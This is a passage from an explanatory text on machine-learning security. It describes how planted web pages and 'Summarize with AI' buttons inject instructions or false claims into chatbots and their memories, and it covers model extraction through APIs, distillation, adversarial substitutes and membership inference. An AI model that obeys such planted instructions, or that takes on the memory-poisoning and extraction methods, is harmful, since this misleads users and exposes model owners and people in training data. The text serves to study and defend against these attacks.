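Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tried something similar on the open web. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, he says he had been tipped off that changing what AI tools tell people could be as easy as publishing a blog post. He wrote an article on his personal website, which gets little traffic, about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, and cited the results of a contest in South Dakota. Germain's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* reports that the job took him 20 minutes and that ChatGPT and Google were soon giving anyone who asked the false answer that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist in the world.

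He had chosen an easy target. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data shows a flat line for searches on the topic, so one page can dominate it. With no honest page to compete against, a planted page meets the retrieval condition almost automatically. This would presumably be much harder for a question like who runs OpenAI, which thousands of pages answer correctly. But people also ask about small firms, local tradesmen and obscure supplements, many of which have hardly more coverage than competitive eating among journalists.

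### Companies that want to be remembered

Some businesses already try to influence assistants with instructions. Microsoft (2026) describes websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combines a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first. Many assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. If the assistant saves the instruction in those notes, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

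Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to free tools that add such buttons to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

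These figures count attempts, whether or not they worked. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

The buttons are harder to defend against than ordinary indirect prompt injection, such as a hidden line on a web page, which reaches the assistant as part of the material it is reading. A button puts its text in the box where the user types, so the assistant has good reason to take it for the user's own request. Microsoft advises people to check where such a link leads before clicking, and to review the assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. An assistant could also ask before saving a new memory, although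 a user who has just clicked a button may well say yes.

### The Pravda network

The best-known large-scale attempt to influence chatbots is probably that of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republishes claims from Russian state media, officials and sympathetic commentators. According to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), an audit by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard concludes that the articles are meant for search engines and AI systems. It also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference there that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan's remark shows only ambition, but the audit also tried to measure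 the network's effect on chatbots.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to them as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a prompt designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and did neither in 18.22%. When asked why President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten accepted the false premise.

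It is less clear how much of this came from Pravda. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda article. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 of those had no such link, although two of the chatbots never cite sources. Because the network mostly republishes other people's claims, a chatbot could easily have found the same story elsewhere.

#### The dispute over the method

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed research note, criticises the audit's methods. NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, and some of them were obscure or designed to get round safety filters. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated a claim with a warning attached, as its scoring rules confirm.

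The note reports a different test, from April 2025. Researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from Manchester and four times from Bern, for 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda links appeared in 34 answers, but only four used them to back up a false claim. Nearly all the links appeared when the question closely matched a story that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The researchers attribute the links to data voids, topics on which reliable information is scarce, and find little evidence that Russia has successfully "groomed" the models.

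McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard told the German broadcaster DW that prompts designed to produce misinformation were more likely to do so, but that neutral and leading questions did too. That answers only part of the criticism, because the count still includes the warnings. The 5% figure is also weak, because it rests on 13 questions and three of the four chatbots rarely changed their verdict when asked again. The 416 answers therefore provide much less evidence than 416 independent ones would, and a few different questions might have changed the result a lot.

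#### Later audits

NewsGuard repeated its test in January 2026 with five of the network's claims. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA*, a Portuguese news report, also describes a France 24 test in which journalists asked Copilot whether a Dane had died in an attack on a flight school in the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Copilot correctly rejected the story in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovene. However, Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that chatbots named Pravda as a source for only two of 30 queries from the German broadcaster NDR.

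Two audits from 2026 cover other Kremlin-aligned sites. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports on a study in which the British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a Global Disinformation Index (GDI) study, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics chosen for having little or no mainstream coverage.

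| Audit | Subject of the questions | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims | 33.55% | Repeated, with or without a warning |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Pravda claims, 13 questions | 5% | Confirmed |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 5 Pravda claims | About 50% | Repeated as true, according to Pplware |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from the fake rights group | 16.6% | Endorsed, or treated as a legitimate part of the debate |
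| GDI, October 2026 | Claims in data voids | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) | Repeated, with or without a warning |

These rates can't be read as a trend, because the audits asked different questions and counted different things. The GDI figures would be much lower if they counted only answers that presented a claim as true. Claude did so in 28% of the answers that repeated a claim and Mistral in 48%, or about a fifth and a third of all their answers. Asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counts that answer as a repeat, although it is roughly what a careful newspaper would print. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from denying the claim to stating it as fact.

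The companies' replies to the Demos study were mostly about what it had tested. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the model in question had since been retired and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral distinguished between its raw models, which Demos used, and a finished product with its own reasoning and context checks. A source familiar with Anthropic described a team that works to detect foreign influence operations. xAI and Google had not replied by the time of publication. OpenAI and Mistral have a fair point that this limits what the study can show about what ordinary users see, but the point is weaker when a developer builds a news service on the raw model.

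### Attacked, or just credulous?

The data-void explanation is compatible with deliberate manipulation, though the two are often presented as alternatives. According to the research note, successful grooming should put Pravda links in answers to all kinds of questions. But an attacker with limited resources would surely do what Germain did and publish on a subject nobody else has covered. The note acknowledges that someone can create a data void on purpose, and *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how propaganda exploits them. The main remaining disagreement is over how often such manipulation works.

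It is unclear whether these cases count as attacks on the model. Germain's blog post is prediction manipulation if judged by his aim, since he published a false claim to get a false answer. But the model worked as designed, and it would have given the same answer if the page had been a joke or an honest mistake. Similarly, if a junior researcher had copied the claim into a report, the editor would call the researcher gullible rather than say they had been hacked.

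The comparison with a human researcher does not hold for injected instructions. A careful researcher might believe a false page but would not obey a line in it ordering all researchers to recommend a kettle. People rarely have this fault, so it makes more sense to treat it as a security flaw in the model.

People who see false pages as attacks will naturally try to find the attackers, block their sites and remove their pages. GDI tested blocking by excluding a list of 191 sites from Claude's searches. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for one with it. But the answers agreed with the false claim about as often with the list as without it, 10 times in one condition and 13 in the other. A test of 34 answers is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but NewsGuard had predicted that blocking would be difficult, because the Pravda network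 keeps adding domains and blocking all of them would not affect the original sources of its claims.

If the problem is poor judgement, the model should treat a thinly supported claim with caution whoever wrote it. It should name the source, mention when there is only one, and sometimes decline to answer. The research note also recommends warnings on searches that run into a data void, and more support for the journalism that would fill it. This approach would also help with honest errors, which block lists don't cover. But attackers can imitate whatever the model takes as a sign of reliability. According to the Demos researchers, the fake rights group surrounded its documents with hundreds of small technical details that made it look like a genuine organisation.

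### Ranking sources and counting votes

A search system can give more weight to sources with a good record. This puts new websites at a disadvantage, including honest ones, and encourages attackers to get their text onto sites that already rank well. Microsoft points out that even reputable sites have comment sections, and that an assistant that treats the site as reliable may treat the comments as reliable too.

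Voting can also limit the damage from planted passages, as it did for poisoned training data. The model answers the question once from each passage, without seeing the others, and the system returns the most common answer, so each planted passage controls at most one vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, and all the honest ones support the right answer. Each planted text that gets in pushes out an honest one, so with r of them the right answer wins as long as

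10 − r > r

which allows up to four planted passages. The texts in PoisonedRAG would still have won nearly every vote, because they took nearly every place. The system therefore also needs a limit, such as one passage per site, and an attacker with 150 domains can get round that limit.

Voting also fails when the answer has to combine facts from two passages, because neither is enough by itself. In a data void there may be only one passage, so there are no others to outvote it. Requiring three independent sources for an answer would have stopped the hot dog claim, but it would also stop an assistant from giving a village shop's opening hours if they appear only on the shop's own website.

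### Keeping instructions out of the data

To defend against injected instructions, a developer can mark retrieved text as data and train the model to follow instructions only from the user. The training resembles adversarial training for images. The developer puts instructions into documents and rewards the model for continuing with the user's request. But the model shouldn't learn to ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want help following a recipe or filling in a form.

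A stricter design limits what the model can do after reading untrusted text. For example, one model might read the web pages and return only a product name from a fixed list, while a second model, which never sees the pages, handles the user's email and calendar. This protects the user's accounts better than the accuracy of the answer, because a hidden instruction could still change which product the first model picks but couldn't make the second one send an email.

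None of this helps with a page that is merely false, because the false claim is data and the system treats it as data. It doesn't help much with Microsoft's buttons either, because their instructions reach the assistant as if the user had written them. Microsoft says Copilot's protections include separating user instructions from external content, filtering out known injection patterns, and letting users see and control what the assistant remembers.

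### Detectors

Some detectors look for text with high perplexity, but the false passages in PoisonedRAG are fluent because GPT-4 wrote them. Zou and colleagues found that neither perplexity filters nor paraphrasing was a sufficient defense. *RevPRAG* (2024) proposes checking the language model's activations, the internal signals it produces while answering, for signs that the answer came from a planted passage.

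Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies that detected injected instructions with few errors. But as with image classifiers, such results may not hold under adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both prompt injection and jailbreaks.

Even when nobody is trying to evade a detector, most of its alarms can be false if planted pages are rare. Suppose 100 of every million web pages contain a planted instruction, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest pages. It will flag 99 planted pages and 9,999 honest ones, so about 99 in every 100 alarms will be false. A search system can probably drop every flagged page without much harm when plenty of other pages cover the same subject, but in a data void it may drop the only honest page.

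## Copying a model through its answers

Every attack described so far succeeds when a model gives a wrong answer. Someone who wants to copy a model needs its ordinary answers, because the copy is trained on them and errors would make it less accurate. The owner loses the fees the thief would have paid, or a lead over a competitor.

### Solving for the parameters

The toy fraud detector gave up its three parameters to three queries. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that the same method worked on commercial services, which answer queries through an interface for programs called an API. The simplest target is logistic regression, the kind of model the toy detector uses. With d inputs, weights w₁ to w_d and a bias b, the log-odds of the score p are

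ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The attacker chose the inputs and can work out the left-hand side from the score, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. There are d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 suitable queries determine them all. With two inputs, three queries are enough:

| Input | Score returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0 | b = 0 |
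| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | w₂ + b = −1 |

The bias is 0 and the weights are 1 and −1. The attacker can now calculate the score for any other input, such as 0.881 for (3, 1), without sending another query. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) would not have revealed w₂, because their second value is always zero, so w₂ never affects the score.

The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on how many input features it takes, regardless of how much data the owner paid to collect. Tramèr and colleagues copied a range of two-class logistic regression models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At the prices Google then charged, each copy would have cost less than ten cents.

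They also attacked models on two live services, Amazon and BigML. They had trained these models themselves on public data, so nobody lost anything.

| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | People's incomes | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
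| BigML | Decision tree | A survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The two Amazon attacks cost 7 and 15 cents.

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input and gives the same score to every input that reaches the same end point, so the attacker has no equation to solve. But a score with many decimal places identifies the end point. The attacker changes one feature at a time and watches for the score to change, which reveals the tests the tree applied. A version of the equation method worked on small neural networks. Copying one with 2,225 unknown parameters took 11,125 queries, five for each parameter, and the copy matched the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

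### The right answers or the same answers

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a copy's accuracy, which is how often it is right, from its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the original. Suppose the original gets 90 of 100 test inputs right. A copy that gives the same 100 answers, including the mistakes, has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A copy that gets all 100 right has 100% accuracy but 90% fidelity.

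A firm that wants to sell a rival service would prefer the second copy. Someone planning to fool the original model needs the first, because they want to study the original's mistakes.

Copying a model's answers on every possible input is much harder than copying them on the usual ones. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some tiny networks behave differently on a small set of inputs that an attacker can find only by luck. If each number in the input can take 256 values, copying a network with a layer of just 12 units can require billions of queries. This matters little to the rival firm, since ordinary inputs almost never fall in that set. Jagielski and colleagues did recover working equivalents of real two-layer networks from high-precision answers. Even then, an attacker can't recover the exact parameters, because doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves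 every answer unchanged.

Training a copy on the original's answers also has limits. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had the original training data and all the training settings, yet the best copy agreed with the original only 93.4% of the time.

### The last layer of a production language model

None of these methods for recovering parameters works on a large language model, which has far more parameters and takes in words rather than numbers the attacker can adjust slightly. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer by starting from the output end.

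At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The last layer calculates these scores by multiplying a much shorter list of internal numbers by a table of weights, W. In one version of LLaMA, a model with public parameters, the internal list has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

An attacker can work out the length of the short internal list from the long lists of scores. In a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and an internal list of two numbers, one prompt might produce the scores (1, 0, 1, 2) and another (0, 1, 1, −1). A third might produce (2, 3, 5, 1), which is twice the first plus three times the second. Every further prompt will also give some mixture of the first two, so an attacker who has seen enough of them can tell that the internal list has two numbers. On Pythia-1.4B, another public model, the researchers collected about 2,048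 lists of scores before new ones were just mixtures of those they already had, which matches the true length of its internal list, 2,048.

An attacker can also recover W from the same lists of scores, up to a change in how the model represents its internal numbers. Doubling an internal number and halving the matching column of W would produce the same scores, so no number of queries can distinguish the two versions.

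OpenAI's service returned only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues gave a large bonus to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside a fixed reference token. Subtracting the bonus then gave the four scores relative to the reference. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the basic version of the attack needs 25,000 queries to get the full list of scores for one prompt.

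OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed that the sizes were right:

| OpenAI model | Length of the internal list | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

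Where the table gives an estimate, the researchers did not extract the layer, to keep those weights secure. They deleted what they had extracted from the other two models.

The extracted layer is a small part of the model, holding under 2% of the about 7 billion parameters in the LLaMA version above. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had. But no one had previously extracted precise information from a deployed model of this kind, and they did it through two settings that looked harmless. OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

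### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

A competitor has little use for one layer of a language model, but can copy much of the model's behaviour without learning any of its parameters by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. It needs only ordinary text answers, so restricting scores and bonuses doesn't stop it. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

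In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June the company told two US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave larger figures and added more companies:

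| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Ranking the companies by total would mislead because the periods differ too much. DeepSeek's daily rate, for example, was more than three times Moonshot's. The totals also don't measure how much each company copied. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

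These are one company's figures about its competitors, and outsiders can't check the account records behind them. Anthropic says it identified the February companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners. The US government has since made similar accusations. In September, the signals intelligence agency NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and said they had taken billions of tokens from American models, probably with their government's awareness, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. This makes the basic claim more credible, though American security agencies aren't neutral judges of Chinese companies.

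The accused companies have said little. None of the first three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations, and Alibaba didn't answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He calls distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. Anthropic's September report later accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of conversations with Claude. A memo from Fudan University points out that Anthropic turned the matter into one of national security and used it to argue for controls on chip exports. Anthropic has long favoured such controls, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese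 firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes. This gave it a motive to publish the figures, but doesn't show that they are wrong.

#### Is it theft?

Both sides accept that distillation is a normal technique. The accusation is about permission, which Tian's point doesn't address. Copying a model's behaviour without permission is model theft in the sense used here, even if the parameters never leave the owner's computers. Opening accounts with false names and stolen credit cards is fraud, whatever the account holder does with the answers.

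The harder case is a customer who pays in their own name and then trains a model on the answers, against the terms of service. Fortune (2026) raises the question of where industry-standard practice begins, and this customer is close to that boundary. The owner still has the model and has been paid for every answer, so breach of contract may describe the case better than theft. AI developers are also in an awkward position to complain, since they have trained their own models on a great deal of text without the writers' permission.

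### Taking the file

A thief who breaks into the owner's computers, or bribes an employee, can take the parameters directly and get an exact copy of the model, including its mistakes. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters is a 14-gigabyte file, which fits on a memory stick. Limiting queries doesn't prevent this kind of theft, so the owner has to rely on ordinary security, such as encryption and strict control over who can read the file.

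An attacker with physical access can also copy a model without having its file. Jagielski and colleagues describe work that recovered a network's behaviour by measuring the power used by the chip that ran it.

### What the defences cost honest users

The most direct defence against equation solving is to return less information. If the service in the worked example rounded its scores to one decimal place, it would return 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, and the attacker would calculate weights of 0.85 and −0.85. The copy's scores would be slightly wrong, but it would still put every input on the same side of 0.5 as the original. The attacker could also reduce the error by sending more queries. Rounding makes the scores less precise for honest users too, so a bank could no longer pick out the purchases closest to its threshold for a person to check.

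Returning only labels, without confidence scores, makes copying even harder. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries to copy the models that had taken 41 on average, using the method Lowd and Meek had devised for spam filters. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, that would still have cost about a dollar. But a bank that receives only "fraud" or "honest" can't set its own threshold for flagging fraud.

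A language-model provider can remove the logit bias setting, but some customers use it to make a model answer in a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would keep part of this function. Adding random noise to the scores would also stop their attack but might make the model less useful. Hiding only the log-probabilities isn't enough, because an attacker who can still set biases can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token. This takes about 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25.

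Query limits work badly against people who can open many accounts. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report come to about 670 per account. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so a limit low enough to stop the copying would also block legitimate users.

Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a harmless request for data analysis that arrives tens of thousands of times, slightly reworded, from hundreds of coordinated accounts. To do this, the provider has to keep and compare its customers' queries, which reduces their privacy. An honest company that runs the same prompt over every invoice may also be flagged. Anthropic asks some suspicious accounts to prove who they are and bans those that don't, which will also shut out honest people who can't or won't show identification. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can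 often evade systems that detect malicious queries.

Claude also now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training another model. Users who want to check how it reached an answer also see only the summary.

A watermark may help a provider prove that its model was copied, though it doesn't prevent copying. The provider secretly marks half the vocabulary and makes the model choose marked words slightly more than half the time, say 55%. In 10,000 words of the model's output, about 5,500 would be marked. Text without the watermark would have about 5,000, and chance would rarely change that count by more than 100. A model trained on enough of the watermarked output may also favor marked words, which the provider can then test for. The copier can weaken the evidence by paraphrasing the answers before training. The watermark also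 makes the wording slightly less natural for honest customers and lets others trace their text to the model.

Terms of service can forbid customers from training competing models on a model's answers. This gives the provider grounds to close accounts and sue, but a lawsuit has limited use against a company in a country whose courts won't enforce the judgment. The terms can also deter researchers and small firms with legitimate projects. Anthropic also withholds commercial access from everyone in China, most of whom have never tried to distil a model.

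### A copy to practise on

Model theft can be the first stage of prediction manipulation. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, wanted to fool image classifiers that returned only labels, so they had no scores to solve for and no gradient to follow. They trained a substitute instead:

1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten pictures of each digit.
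2. Query the target for a label for each one.
3. Train a network of their own on those labels.
4. Use the substitute's gradients to move each picture in a direction in which its answer changes quickly, and add the new pictures to the set.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new pictures, and stop after a few rounds.

The set doubles each time, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. The substitutes failed to learn when the new pictures were random noise. The pictures in step 4 lie where the target's answer is likely to change, and the attacker needs to know where that boundary is. The method aims to give the substitute a similar boundary, not to maximise its accuracy.

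With the substitute's parameters in hand, the attackers made adversarial examples against it and relied on transferability to carry them over to the target.

| Service that hosted the target | Adversarial examples that fooled it |
|---|---|
| MetaMind | 84.24% |
| Amazon | 96.19% |
| Google | 88.94% |

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that the Amazon and Google attacks each used only 800 label queries. As in Tramèr and colleagues' work, the researchers had created the target models in their own accounts. The attacks were untargeted, and a real attacker who needs one particular answer would find the task harder.

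The attackers also used the substitute to get past defences meant to make adversarial examples harder to create. Those defences changed the target model, but the attackers calculated their examples on the substitute, which had no such defences.

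## Finding out what a model was trained on

Data inference, unlike model theft, harms the people or organisations whose records went into the training data, and the model may work perfectly throughout. It takes four main forms:

- Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training set, as with the bank's customers in debt counselling.
- Attribute inference fills in a missing fact about somebody, such as one answer in a survey when the attacker knows the others.
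- Model inversion reconstructs what a model associates with one of its answers, such as a face from a name.
- Training-data extraction recovers the records themselves, such as an email signature with a phone number.

A model can also reveal things about people whose data it never used. If a medical model shows that a visible trait often goes with a genetic disease, anyone could use that link to guess the health of strangers who have the trait. Deleting one patient's record wouldn't change that. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) therefore focuses on what a model reveals about people in its training set beyond what it reveals about everybody else.

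### An answer from a survey and a face from a name

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes an attack on a public decision tree built from a survey about how Americans like their steak. The survey also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. An attacker who knows most of a respondent's other answers tries "yes" and "no" for the cheating question and sees which path through the tree each answer follows. The tree's description included the number of respondents on each path, which helps the attacker judge which answer is more likely.

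Among 332 respondents, the attack identified 21.1% of those who had admitted cheating, with no false positives. It was much less precise for people outside the training data. Its overall accuracy was 86.4%, only slightly better than the 82.9% from guessing "no" every time, which would identify none of the people who had admitted cheating.

Fredrikson and colleagues call this model inversion too, but the term now more often refers to attacks like their second one, on face recognition. The attacker has a person's name and a model that returns a confidence score for each name it can output. Starting from a blank image, the attacker repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the score for that name. The method uses gradients, like the attacks on image classifiers, but the image doesn't have to stay close to an original picture.

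The researchers tried this on three models trained on black-and-white photographs of 40 people. With the simplest model, producing each face took 1.4 seconds. People who saw the results picked the right person from five photographs, or correctly said that the person wasn't there, 75% of the time. Random guessing would have been right just under 20% of the time. The other two models took 11 and 21 minutes and produced blurrier faces.

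Shokri and colleagues point out that model inversion doesn't recover an actual training record. When they tried it on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the images were unrecognisable or, at best, vaguely resembled an average of all the images in a class, such as trucks. Face recognition is more vulnerable because each class is one person, so even an average of the class looks like that person.

### Shadow models

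Membership inference works because training lowers a model's loss more on its training records than on new ones. The gap is widest when the model has overfitted, meaning it has learned details of its training records that don't hold for other data.

The simplest membership test flags every record whose loss is below some threshold. Shokri and colleagues instead trained a second model to recognise the difference:

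1. Collect records similar to the target's training data.
2. Train several "shadow" models on different samples of them, using the same method or commercial service as the target.
3. Query each shadow model with records from its training set and with others. Label the outputs "in" or "out".
4. Train an attack model to tell the "in" outputs from the "out" outputs.
5. Query the target with the record of interest and give its output to the attack model.

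The attacker can do step 4 because they chose the shadow models' training data, so they know the right labels. An attacker with no similar data can make some up by changing random records and keeping the changes that raise the target model's confidence. In one test, this took 156 queries per record. The attack remained precise but found only about half of the members.

These results are for models that Shokri and colleagues trained on Google's service. Precision is the share of flagged records that were in the training set. Half of the tested records were in the training set, so guessing would give 50% precision.

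| What the model predicted | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above or below $50,000 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Shopping style, 2 classes | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shopping style, 100 classes | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Main procedure in a hospital stay, 100 classes | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

Overfitting isn't the only reason a model reveals which records it was trained on. On the shopping data with 100 classes, Amazon's default model had a wider gap than Google's between accuracy on training records (94.1%) and accuracy on new ones (46.8%). But the attack's median precision was 74% against Amazon's model, compared with 94% against Google's.

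### Why average accuracy misleads

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks that try to tell whether a person's data was used to train a model. One is always right about 0.1% of people and guesses at random for the rest. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy.

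The simple loss test, which guesses that pictures with low loss were in the training set, had an average accuracy of about 60% on a CIFAR-10 classifier. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. It was right about all of the 1% with the highest loss, so it was good at recognising pictures that were not in the training set, which threatens privacy much less than identifying members.

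They therefore recommend measuring the true-positive rate, the share of members an attack flags, at a very low false-positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents, and an attacker tests everybody:

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Average accuracy | Patients flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
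|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 600 | 39,600 | 1.5% |
| 8.4% | 0.1% | 54% | 84 | 99 | 46% |
| 2.2% | 0.001% | 51% | 22 | 1 | 96% |

The attack with the lowest average accuracy is the only one whose flags an attacker could rely on. The last two rows give the rates that Carlini and colleagues' own attack achieved on CIFAR-10.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single loss threshold treats all records alike, but some are easier to classify than others. A model may be confident about an ordinary photograph of a lorry whether or not it was trained on that photograph, but confident about an unusual one only if it was trained on it. Carlini and colleagues therefore use shadow models to estimate what loss to expect for each record.

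They train many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without it. For each one, they convert the confidence p in the correct label to log-odds, φ = ln(p/(1 − p)), because these values roughly follow a bell curve. They then fit one curve to the "in" models, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and another to the "out" models. Finally, they query the target and compute

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

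where N is the height of the bell curve at the observed φ. A large Λ means that the target's answer is much more typical of models trained on the record.

Here is a toy example in which every curve has a standard deviation of 1:

| Picture | μ_in | μ_out | Target's confidence | Target's log-odds | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lorry | 6 | 5.5 | 99.8% | 6 | 1.1 |
| Strange lorry | 4 | 0 | 97.1% | 3.5 | 403 |

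The loss test would rate the ordinary lorry as more likely to have been in the training set because the target model is more confident about it. But that confidence is almost no evidence, since the model would probably have been as confident without training on that picture. The strange lorry would be very unlikely to get its score unless the model had trained on it.

Carlini and colleagues compared their attack with earlier ones on CIFAR-10, using 256 shadow models:

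| Attack | Average accuracy | True positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Each shadow model took about six minutes to train, so training all 256 one after another would take about 26 hours. The attack worked equally well when the shadow models shared no training pictures with the target, but less well when their pictures came from a different source than the target's. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still describes the attack as the state of the art for attackers who can train enough shadow models.

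The risk varies between training examples. When Carlini and colleagues added unusual pictures to the training set, these were easier to detect than typical ones, and mislabelled pictures were the easiest. In medical data, patients with unusual combinations of conditions may well be the most exposed.

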